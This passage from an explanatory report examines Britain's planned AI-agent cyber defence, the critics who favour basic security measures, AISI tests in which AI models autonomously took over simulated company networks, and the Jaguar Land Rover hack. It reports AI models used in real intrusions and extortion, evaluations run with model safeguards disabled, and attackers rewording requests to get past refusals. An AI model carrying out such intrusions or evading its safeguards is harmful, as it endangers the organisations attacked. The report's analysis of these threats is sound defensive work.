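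It is also unclear whether the agents would be reliable enough. Haigh wrote that users would need to trust them to make safe and significant changes in real time. But The Record pointed out that fully autonomous fixing of vulnerabilities did not yet exist when the NCSC published its plan. The NCSC also said some of the functions would need significant progress in research.

Haigh also acknowledged "significant delivery challenges". Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio thought the hardest part would be getting organisations to adopt the system, because many that the country depends on still have old equipment and slow patching schedules. An agent may find a flaw in seconds, but the owner still has to replace any machine that is too old to patch.

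## The case for ordinary security measures first

Some practitioners think organisations should concentrate on long-established security measures, because those would already stop most attacks. The fullest statement of this view is *Machine Speed is a lie*, an essay that Marcus Hutchins published on his website, MalwareTech, in September 2026. Hutchins is best known for stopping WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread around the world in 2017. He criticises "machine speed" defence in general, especially the companies that sell it, and doesn't mention GCHQ or the British plan.

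People at several security companies made a similar point about the plan itself after the NCSC published details in July. Michael Jepson runs penetration testing (breaking into clients' networks with their permission) at CybaVerse. He told Computer Weekly that people always blame unpatched software, but testers also commonly find weak passwords, badly enforced two-factor login and wrong settings. SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) quotes him as saying that asset management, access control, patching and monitoring "should be where the focus sits". Pete Luban of AttackIQ said that future-facing defence "will not mean much if preventable weaknesses remain open". Michael Adjei of Illumio warned that agents could make an organisation's existing weaknesses worse if its data and identity checks were poor.

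None of the three opposed the plan, and Jepson called it "a welcome ambition". Their employers have a commercial interest in the subject. Illumio's main product, for example, divides up networks, which is one of the ordinary measures.

### Losing the race after the alarm

Hutchins's main argument is about time. He focuses on ransomware gangs, which usually start with one computer or one stolen account. They then look for an administrator's credentials so they can encrypt the whole network instead of a single laptop. He cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to reach a second machine or gain higher privileges.

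Before that happens, the defenders have to get through four steps:

1. **Alert.** Detection software notices something suspicious and raises an alarm.
2. **Triage.** An analyst works out whether the alarm is real.
3. **Incident decision.** Somebody declares an incident, and managers decide what to do about it.
4. **Remediation.** Staff disconnect machines, lock and replace stolen credentials, and close any way back in.

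AI products for security operations centres mostly speed up triage. But in many organisations the centre does not directly control remediation, and other departments have to agree to it first. Hutchins says the whole process can take days.

In his example, remediation takes 30 minutes and the average intruder spreads in 29, so remediation finishes a minute too late even if triage takes a millisecond. Any time spent on the incident decision adds to the delay. If triage takes 20 minutes, the decision 40 and remediation 30, the whole response takes 90 minutes. Instant triage would cut that to 70, still more than twice as long as the average intruder needs to spread.

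A quick response can also fail to keep the intruder out. An analyst may wipe the infected laptop but leave a stolen password active because changing it would disrupt whoever uses it. The intruder may already have used that password to get into another machine, or could use it to return later.

In the example, faster triage isn't enough, but it can still help. The 29 minutes is an average, and some intruders take much longer. A company that cuts its response from 90 minutes to 70 will beat intruders who need 80. Hutchins accepts that any gain in speed would lower attackers' success rate as long as accuracy doesn't suffer.

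The argument is stronger against the detect-and-flag system that LBC described in May than against the July plan. The agents in the July plan would also contain attacks, so they could shorten the later steps too.

Hutchins doubts that agents can do this reliably, because the defender's agent has the harder job. An attacker's agent only has to reach its goal, and it usually gets immediate feedback on whether a step has worked. The defender's agent has to work out where the intruder is, what they have taken, which response to use and whether it succeeded. It also has to avoid false alarms, keep services running and stay within the law.

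### Taking away what the intruder needs

Preventive measures avoid the race. In the water company example, a criminal has logged in with an engineer's password. If a technician had repaired the engineer's laptop remotely that afternoon using an administrator account, and the connection never closed properly, Windows may still hold a hash (a scrambled version) of the technician's password in memory. Many systems accept the hash in place of the password, so the criminal can copy it and log in to other machines as the technician.

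The company could have blocked this with Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps such secrets in a sealed-off area which an intruder on the laptop cannot reach. It could also have banned the use of powerful accounts on ordinary laptops, which would have left no valuable hash to steal.

Many organisations also set up every computer with the same local administrator password, so an attacker who steals the password hash from one machine can use it to log in to all the others. Another Windows tool, LAPS, gives each machine a different password.

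Dividing the network, or segmentation, limits where the criminal can go even with a working password. The engineer's laptop rarely needs to connect directly to anybody else's, so a firewall can block those connections. With minimal privileges, the engineer's account opens only the systems he needs for his job, so whoever steals it can reach only those.

None of these measures has to be fast, because a criminal can't find a hash that isn't there, however long they search.

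Hutchins's other main recommendation is to have detection software react to some alerts without waiting for a person. When it detects passwords being copied out of a machine's memory, it would immediately cut the machine off from the network and the internet, and lock the accounts involved. Such alerts are rarely false, because staff hardly ever trigger them by accident. Almost every product of this kind can already respond this way by following a fixed rule, without generative AI. Hutchins reasons that a company can always reconnect a laptop, but can't undo a ransomware attack on its whole network. Automatic disconnection makes sense for an office laptop, but is much riskier for a machine that controls pumps.

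This is machine-speed defence too. Hutchins objects to using slow and sometimes inaccurate language models where a simple rule would do, not to software that acts before anybody has looked at the alert.

According to ITPro, the NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or attacks on remote services. An intruder with a valid account can look like an employee for quite a while. A simple rule that isolated every machine with an odd login would also disconnect a lot of engineers who were just working late. An agent that could check the rota and the account's history might tell those engineers from intruders, and this is probably where AI could add most to Hutchins's list.

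His answer to the official worry about a flood of newly discovered flaws is less complete. He argues that an intruder who uses an unknown flaw is still on a network the defender controls, and has to take further steps there that software can detect. That works well for a company with strong internal barriers, but it doesn't help much if the flaw is in the barrier itself, or if the first machine reached holds everything the intruder wants.

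Hutchins also says that few attackers use generative AI so far. *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, flyingpenguin's reply on a security blog, objects that this claim rests on private experience nobody else can check. The blogger also points out that Hutchins trusts CrowdStrike's breakout times but rejects the same company's figure for AI-enabled attackers. The blogger still agrees with him about the defences, because they work whether or not the attacker uses AI.

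### Decades of the same advice

Many organisations still haven't taken basic security measures, most of which they have heard about before. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned by the science department (DSIT) and the Home Office, covered 2,112 British businesses in late 2025. Only 47% used any two-factor login, and 34% had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. The share with controls in all five areas of Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security standard, was 24%, down from 29% five years earlier. Those areas are firewalls, secure settings, access control, malware protection and patching.

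Most British businesses are tiny, so the overall figures make the organisations that matter most to GCHQ look worse than they are. Among large businesses, 90% reported requiring two-factor login and 70% reported having controls in all five areas, which still leaves three in ten without controls in at least one area.

The government has similar problems. The UK's *Government Cyber Action Plan*, published in January 2026, estimates that 28% of government technology is "legacy", meaning old systems that modern security measures often can't defend. Inspections in the first year of a new scheme found widespread weakness in how government organisations track and monitor equipment and plan for incidents. The government had wanted all its organisations to be able to withstand known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030, but the plan concedes that this is no longer achievable.

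Years of advice have not persuaded a quarter of businesses to cover all five basics, so repeating it isn't much of a national strategy. But the same gaps would also hold back AI agents. An agent can't protect a server that nobody has listed, and Jepson similarly said that national-scale automation would be only as good as each organisation's view of its own risks. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supported the plan and thought people should assume that autonomous attacks are coming, but he said that AI couldn't make up for weak segmentation, unpatched systems or confusion about who is responsible for them.

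Some old industrial equipment is difficult to patch safely, whether a person or an AI agent does the work. Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell told ITPro that owners should separate such equipment from other systems, restrict access to it with firewalls and watch it for unusual activity. So the best protection for a thirty-year-old pump controller is probably still an ordinary measure, though not a cheap one. Hutchins admits that executives often see this sort of work as slow, expensive and disruptive, which is partly why they buy alarms instead.

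### Whether agents could do the neglected work

Agents might also do the basic security work that people neglect. Hutchins recommends largely the same system hardening that the NCSC and the AI Security Institute envisage for AI. An agent could look for reused administrator passwords, find accounts with more access than their owners need, and propose firewall rules for a network that nobody has yet divided into segments.

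Jepson is sceptical because much of what he sees is "a process or configuration failure" rather than a technical flaw that an agent would flag. He is probably right about processes, such as a help desk that resets passwords for anyone who sounds convincing. He seems too pessimistic about configuration, because software can easily check whether an account has two-factor login, just as Web Check used to look for common problems on websites.

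Fixing problems may be harder than finding them, as the slow responses to Early Warning alerts suggest. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked what would happen to a national scanner's findings, and whether they would "simply disappear into the abyss". An agent that only finds more flaws would add to a backlog that staff are already failing to clear.

So the agents would have to make the changes themselves, which requires the owner's permission. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks this is the main obstacle. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he said automating defence was generally more a problem of organisational politics than a technical one, because defenders, unlike attackers, can't risk breaking things. He hoped research into which actions are safe would eventually let agents automate hardening.

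Organisations with the weakest basic security may be the last to benefit from AI-enabled defence. According to techUK, the NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most, while those with old technology and little money fall behind and become more attractive targets. The NCSC also sees a chance for AI to bring advanced protection to organisations that could not afford it before. A shared national system might help them, but only if it reaches beyond the large operators and government departments the NCSC plans to start with.

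### What nobody disputes

The NCSC and its critics mostly agree on what organisations should do today. Chismon said that organisations can't afford to sit and wait for AI agents to defend them, and that they should go on strengthening their systems by traditional means. In June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), including Richard Horne of the NCSC, issued a joint statement asking business leaders to reduce their exposure to the internet, patch faster, replace old systems, tighten access controls and rehearse incident plans. They admitted that these actions "are not new", and also told defenders to use AI. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence*, guidance that the British NCSC co-wrote, likewise says that AI can significantly improve security but the fundamentals matter most.

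On the day the NCSC published its Cyber Shield plans, ministers launched the Cyber Resilience Pledge, whose 60 founding signatories promised to make security a board responsibility, join Early Warning and require Cyber Essentials across their supply chains. Kevin Curran, a cyber security professor at Ulster University, told SecurityWeek that these were "three modest asks", but that he expected them to become legal requirements eventually.

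The remaining disagreement is about whether to build the agents now. SecurityWeek's reporter replied to Jepson that today's problems already have solutions, even if organisations don't use them, while Cyber Shield is for expected problems that have none. Hutchins would answer that a defence against attackers who have barely appeared is untested by definition. Luban took a position in between, saying security teams couldn't wait for AI-driven attacks to mature before adapting. The long construction time helps his case, because if the system takes five years to build, a government that waits until it clearly needs one will have to manage without it for that long.

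The government doesn't yet have to choose between Cyber Shield and ordinary security measures for lack of money. ITPro reported in November that the government had announced £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield. It had already committed £90 million to wider cyber resilience and more than £210 million to a central unit for improving government security. Later phases of Cyber Shield could cost far more. Skilled staff are harder to find than money, and according to the January action plan, government demand for them is growing faster than supply. At a water company, the same engineers may have to divide up the network and also connect and supervise the agents.

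## How fast attacks have become and how much AI explains

Government officials and critics such as Hutchins agree that defenders are short of time, but disagree about whether AI is the reason. The officials make three claims: attacks have become faster, AI is the reason, and AI can now carry out a whole attack by itself.

There is good evidence that criminals got faster between 2021 and 2025, but little that AI was the main cause. In tests of whole attacks in April 2026, the best AI model usually failed to take over a weakly defended test network. By December, newer models were taking over a much better protected one every time.

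### Breakout times

The 29-minute average in Hutchins's example comes from CrowdStrike, an American company that sells detection software and monitoring. Its annual threat reports give these averages for breakout time, the time a criminal intruder takes to reach a second machine or gain higher privileges:

| Year | Average breakout time | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | |
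| 2022 | 84 minutes | 14% |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | 26% |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | 23% |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | 40% |

According to MalwareTech, the fastest breakout CrowdStrike recorded in 2025 took 27 seconds, and CrowdStrike also saw data theft begin within four minutes. No analyst could read an alert, check it and lock an account in 27 seconds. But that was the record, and a defence that takes five minutes would still be faster than many intruders.

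CrowdStrike can measure only the intrusions it sees, which are mostly on its customers' networks. If its software stops an intruder on the first machine, there is no breakout time, so the average presumably leaves out failed attacks. A few slow intruders can also raise the average a lot. If nine intruders take 20 minutes each and one takes 110, the average is 29 minutes, although all but one were faster.

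CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in the figure, because customers who worry about fast attackers buy faster detection. Hutchins notes that the graph he used came from a press release meant to emphasise AI attacks. That is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact number of minutes. But CrowdStrike began publishing the measure before ChatGPT came out, so the company didn't invent it to sell AI products, and a 70% fall in four years is hard to attribute to marketing.

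Breakout time covers only one part of an attack. It doesn't measure the threat from state hackers who break in and then wait for months, who are a large part of GCHQ's worry about infrastructure, or how quickly attackers start using a newly disclosed vulnerability. In May 2025, the NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* put the time between disclosure and exploitation at days and said AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Organisations would then have to patch faster, which is a different job from catching an intruder within half an hour.

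### What made intruders faster

Hutchins argues that AI can't be the main reason attacks have become faster, because breakout times were falling before criminals had any generative AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first mass-market generative AI product, on 30 November 2022.

CrowdStrike's figures support him less well than he suggests. Only one of the four yearly falls in the table came before ChatGPT, and it was the smallest. The largest came in 2025, when AI models were much better at coding and hacking. Attackers' use of AI could explain this pattern, but so could better criminal software or a larger trade in stolen passwords.

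CrowdStrike also reported an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled" attackers. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting number, and an attacker who uses AI to write a phishing email may still move through the network by hand. It would be more useful to compare the breakout times of intruders who used AI with those of intruders who didn't, but Hutchins looked for reliable data of this kind and found none.

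He also points out that automated attacks are decades old. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, infected about a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 another worm, SQL Slammer, doubled the number of machines it had infected every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. Today, somebody who connects an empty web server to the internet can expect hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins reckons WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time ChatGPT takes to reply to "hello".

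A worm repeats the same attack everywhere and stops where that attack fails. In a typical ransomware attack, software often finds the way in, and then a person looks around the network and decides where to go next. When security companies talk about attackers reaching machine speed, they mostly mean that AI could take over this manual part.

Hutchins thinks a simple script could already get from one stolen account to full control of most networks, because the routes don't vary much. He thinks criminals haven't bothered to automate this because they succeed often enough by hand. He may well be right, in which case criminals could speed up quickly once defenders improve, with or without AI.

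### AI in real attacks

Companies that run AI models have documented some of the clearest cases of attackers using AI, because they can see what their users ask for. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it described a spying campaign that targeted about thirty organisations and got into a few of them, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few main decisions.

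Claude also made mistakes in the spying campaign, such as reporting stolen passwords that did not work. The attack was close to AI-run, but people still directed it and had to check the results.

Some reports of AI attacks turn out to be wrong. The technology press spent weeks covering PromptLock as "the first AI-powered ransomware", but it was a research project at a New York university, and nobody had used it in a real attack. Hutchins cites this to argue that publicity makes AI attacks look far more common than they are. But victims can also easily miss an attacker's use of AI. A company that finds an intruder in its network sees logins and commands, and usually can't tell whether a person, a script or an AI agent sent them.

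Hutchins wrote in September 2026 that most attackers were not adopting generative AI, "at least not yet". He argued that criminals care about what is cheap and good enough, and that ready-made hacking services cost less than building something with AI.

The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September that year, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Organisations in several sectors had faced "agentic offensive frameworks", which connect an AI model to ordinary hacking tools so that it can plan an attack and adjust the next attempt based on the results. Some of the attacks took services offline or gave the attackers a foothold.

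Several of these frameworks, including one called ARTEX, began as legitimate tools for testing clients' security. Criminals adopted them quickly, often with open models that anyone can download, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The security company Infrawatch found such frameworks running on 8,105 machines. Some of these machines probably belong to legitimate testers, so the figure is not a count of attackers.

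This follows from Hutchins's own reasoning. If criminals use whatever is cheap and ready-made, they will use AI as soon as somebody packages it for them.

The NCSC's description of the attacks also supports part of his case. The frameworks mostly got in through old weaknesses such as default passwords, leaked login details and wrong settings. They made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but gave attackers no new abilities. The NCSC's count of 80 nationally significant incidents ended on 31 August, so it covers none of this rise.

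The most prominent suspected case is an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. On 27 November the department announced disruption to some online services. Three days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. The government has not named the tools or published a forensic finding, so AI's role remains unconfirmed. Payments continued as normal, and the department said it had no evidence so far that customers had lost data.

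### From three takeovers in ten to twelve in twelve

Controlled tests show more clearly whether AI can carry out an attack alone. The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs these tests on simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. It gives the model a goal and tools, but no further help.

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that Jarvis cited in his Glasgow speech, on a simulated network called The Last Ones. An attack on this network takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

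The range was an easy target in some ways. AISI had planted weaknesses for the model to find and gave it access to the network from the start. The range had no defensive software and nobody monitoring it, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

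Hutchins considered the same result a failure because the model failed seven times out of ten against a network with no defences. He estimated that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several people to do the job. His estimate is probably too high because he multiplied the full token budget (the amount of text the model may read and write) by the list price. AISI had already put the cost of an equally long run at about $85 for Opus 4.6. Opus is a cheaper model, but that alone can't explain such a large gap.

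The success rate was already out of date when he wrote. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports May tests in which a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial systems and which the earlier version could not finish.

AISI also tracks progress on smaller hacking tasks by comparing models with human experts. It estimates the longest task, measured by the hours an expert would need, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which is about a sixfold increase in a year, and the spring models exceeded that trend. The estimates for the longest tasks are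 uncertain because they rest on only six tasks, and the newest models solved nearly all of those.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the design. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated machine for administrators. AISI did not deliberately add a way in. The model started without a password and had to gain administrative control of the research network.

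OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault stopped another. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Published | Model | Test network | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
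| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run against AISI's hardened cyber range took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

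Unlike earlier models, both also formed ideas about how the protected services behaved, tested those ideas with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It weakens Hutchins's claim that AI only automates well-documented techniques, at least for the best models.

### How far the December result reaches

Twelve successes in a row is a small sample, and would not be very surprising even if the model's true success rate were only about 80%. All twelve were also on the same network, and real networks can be easier or harder to attack. Zero Energy had none of the old equipment or careless users that make real companies easier to attack, but it also had no cloud services, which most companies now use.

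AISI misconfigured a router in the test, which let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI described this as "assumed compromise". So the test shows what the models can do once they are partly inside, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they could have got in from the internet.

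AISI also had to switch off Credential Guard, one of the Windows features Hutchins recommends, because it did not work well on the simulated machines. So the range did not include everything on his list, although it had many more of the basics in place than a typical company.

The biggest gap is that neither people nor AI responded to alarms. The machines ran automatic protection, but there was no security operations centre. In a real company, staff would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and remove it, which is plenty for a team that works around the clock. But the fastest run took only 5 hours 18 minutes, so an attack at that speed that started at 3am would finish at 8.18am, before many offices open.

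AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That would slow an attacker who needs the model's help at every stage. But attackers can reword a request and try again, and safeguards on OpenAI's service don't affect models that people run on their own computers.

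In mid-2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Once developers release an open-weight model, they can't withdraw it or monitor what people do with it.

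Another evaluator, Irregular, reported less one-sided results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the harder "Elite" ones.

Strong test results also don't translate directly into damage. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the evidence on Mythos in mid-2026 and noted sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many hacking tests, yet its release caused no catastrophe. A criminal still has to get hold of a capable model, get around its safeguards, break into the target's systems and avoid detection.

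### Official forecasts

British forecasts of AI attacks have become more specific. In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to increase the number and impact of attacks over the next two years, mostly by improving existing techniques. In May 2025 it saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 unless defences improved. British intelligence assessors use "realistic possibility" to mean a probability of roughly 40–50%.

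GCHQ said in a mid-2026 alert that attack and defence were both likely to be "fundamentally transformed" within months, according to The Record. This was a good forecast for attack capabilities in controlled tests, since OpenAI's models went from failing Zero Energy to beating it every time within one generation. That timescale fits poorly with a defence system planned to take five years.

The NCSC published a longer assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), alongside its annual review in November. The agency thinks it "highly likely" (roughly 80–90%) that a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure will involve AI-powered malware by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Horne named China as the state best placed to use AI against that infrastructure.

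A single ransomware attack in which AI did only a small part of the work would fulfil this forecast. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the same annual review, the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but thinks it unlikely to change their goals. In June, RUSI reported a similar judgement that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028.

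The tone changed again on 1 December, when the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) in response to the Zero Energy result. Peter Haigh warned that any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. He also expected open models to reach similar ability during 2027.

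Haigh cautioned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. His advice was mostly familiar, but he wanted organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, whereas British public bodies typically take 32 days for general vulnerabilities.

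### What the new evidence does to the sceptics' case

Two of Hutchins's factual claims were out of date within three months. He wrote that the best AI often failed against an undefended network and cost more than hiring people. GPT-6.2 Astra has since beaten a much harder network on every attempt, at about a fiftieth of his lowest cost estimate. He also wrote that attackers were barely using AI, but the NCSC has reported a marked rise in their use of it since the month he published.

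His advice has held up better, because the attackers the NCSC saw in the autumn were still getting in through default passwords and bad settings. But he also claimed that proper preventive measures could block "pretty much every path" an attacker would try. Zero Energy had many such measures, and the models found a way through that its designers hadn't known about. This makes it harder to assume that a well-built network will stay secure while nobody is monitoring it, though it doesn't refute him, because Credential Guard was off and the models had a head start from the router.

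The December result doesn't show that AI attackers are quicker than people. The 15-hour median isn't directly comparable with a 29-minute breakout time, because a breakout is only the first move and the models had to take over a whole protected network. But a defence doesn't need to react in seconds to interrupt a 15-hour attack. The strongest argument for acting within minutes is that human criminals were already that fast in 2025.

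With AI, attackers could launch many more attacks at once. The NCSC helped with 337 incidents in its last reporting year. At $168 each, 337 attempts like those on Zero Energy would cost about $57,000, and one group could run them all in the same week. Most would probably fail against real networks with active defenders, but somebody would still have to deal with each one. The number of attacks is a better reason for automated defence than the speed of any single attack, especially for organisations with no night shift.

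The NCSC thinks AI-based defence will eventually be the best answer to automated attackers but will take time to mature. Since April, AISI has wanted to test models against networks with active monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy had neither, so it doesn't show how these models would do against a competent defending team, with or without AI agents.

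## Whether the system would have stopped the Jaguar Land Rover hack

LBC reported that the planned system would make hacks like the one that halted Jaguar Land Rover's factories in 2025 "dramatically less likely", but no official has explained how. Jaguar Land Rover had a security team when it was hacked, unlike AISI's test networks, which had nobody defending them.

According to people familiar with the investigation, the intruders spent at least two months in the company's network before they attacked. The defenders had plenty of time but didn't know anyone was there. A national system could have helped if it could examine activity on the company's own machines, even if it only raised alerts. One that only monitored from outside would probably have missed the intruders.

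### From the June leak to full production in November

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) had a warning in June 2025, when a Jordanian hacker known as Rey, who sells access to other people's networks, published one of its internal network addresses. JLR could tell from this that somebody had got in. It updated software and rebuilt an ageing server that its factories relied on. But a different group of hackers was already in the network and stayed there, according to *Probe links Russia to Jaguar hack that caused $2.5 bn hit*, a June 2026 New York Times investigation by Goldman, Bradley and colleagues.

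That group attacked on Sunday 31 August, with ransomware meant to encrypt the main servers and the backups. The attackers warned JLR not to go to the British authorities and said they would be in touch within 72 hours. JLR brought in the National Crime Agency and the NCSC anyway. It also shut down its systems within hours, which stopped its factories in England, Slovakia, Brazil, China and India.

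Early the next morning, staff at Halewood on Merseyside got an email telling them not to come to work, according to The Record's *Jaguar Land Rover ‘severely disrupted’ by cybersecurity incident*. On 2 September, JLR confirmed the shutdown in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) and said it had no evidence so far that anyone had stolen customer data. On 10 September, it said that "some data has been affected", according to ITPro's *Jaguar Land Rover u-turns on cyber attack containment claims*. On 23 September, JLR put off the restart until at least 1 October.

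By then many suppliers were short of cash. JLR had cancelled or delayed orders, and its staff were paying outstanding invoices manually. Suppliers cut pay and hours, and some laid people off, according to the Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a non-profit that rates the severity of cyber incidents. At least one supplier relied on a personally guaranteed loan to keep operating.

On 28 September the government agreed to guarantee a commercial loan of up to £1.5 billion so that JLR could support its suppliers. The loan fell outside the normal criteria of UK Export Finance, the agency that backs lending to exporters, so the business secretary, Peter Kyle, had to order the agency to go ahead (Mahajan, 2025, *UK Government Backs £1.5bn Loan Guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover*).

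JLR restarted production in stages from 8 October. It began with engines, batteries, and the stamping, body and paint shops, followed by the assembly lines in Slovakia and Solihull (JLR, 2025). It also offered to pay key suppliers up to 120 days earlier than usual. Output was back to normal by mid-November.

### How the intruders got in

JLR has not publicly explained how the hackers got in. As of October 2025, it had not said what type of attack it had suffered, according to the BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts*.

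For months, many people assumed that the Jaguar Land Rover hack had started with a phone call. They inferred this from the reputation of the groups behind Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a collective that had claimed the attack on Telegram. Those groups are known for phoning staff and talking them out of their passwords. SC Media UK, for example, listed the groups' usual tricks when it wrote about the simplicity of the attack. The inference depended on the collective's claim being true.

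The claim now looks false. Ashish Shrestha, JLR's security chief at the time, told a reporter on 18 June 2026 that the attack had involved no social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access (Muncaster, 2026, *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover*). Eight days later, The New York Times reported that a Russian group had got in by exploiting flaws in ageing technology.

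Neither account is official. Goldman and colleagues relied on anonymous sources, and Shrestha no longer worked for JLR. But the two accounts agree that the hackers didn't need to trick anyone, and Shrestha spoke before the newspaper published its story. He also had little to gain by ruling out that an employee was tricked, since the obvious alternative was a technical weakness he could be blamed for.

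It is less clear whether the attackers were working for the Russian state. Some experts think so, partly because JLR never received a ransom demand. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the attackers had promised to make contact and may have given up on getting paid after JLR called in the police and never approached them. A former defence minister called the attack "state-sponsored" in July 2026 but made clear that he wasn't relying on an official assessment, according to UNN's *Russia suspected of large-scale cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover*. The government had not officially blamed anyone by October.

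### Where £1.5 billion and £1.9 billion come from

Press reports have put the hack's cost to the economy at both £1.5 billion and £1.9 billion, but only the £1.9 billion figure is an estimate of losses.

Computer Weekly's report on the May lecture gave the £1.5 billion figure without a source. It is almost certainly the size of the loan guarantee, which is the same amount. The figure is below the whole range of the Cyber Monitoring Centre's estimate, and Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* had reported £1.9 billion the previous October. TechRadar's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack could be the costliest in UK history* also confused the two figures, but by counting £1.5 billion "from government loans" as part of the £1.9 billion.

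A commercial bank, not the government, was to lend JLR the £1.5 billion. The government would cover part of the bank's risk, typically up to 80%, according to the UK Government's *Government backs Jaguar Land Rover with £1.5 billion loan guarantee*. JLR (2026) reported in its annual results that it had not drawn on the loan by 31 March 2026.

The £1.9 billion is the Cyber Monitoring Centre's central estimate, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The Centre, which according to DW is funded by the insurance industry, rates incidents on a five-point scale so that insurers can agree on how bad they were. It rated the JLR attack Category 3, which means the attack cost British organisations between £1 billion and £5 billion and materially affected more than 2,700 of them.

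The Centre added up JLR's lost production, the cost of investigating the attack and rebuilding its IT, and the losses of suppliers, dealers and local businesses. The Centre had no verified figures from JLR, so it used published accounts, sales volumes, industry benchmarks and conversations with people in the sector.

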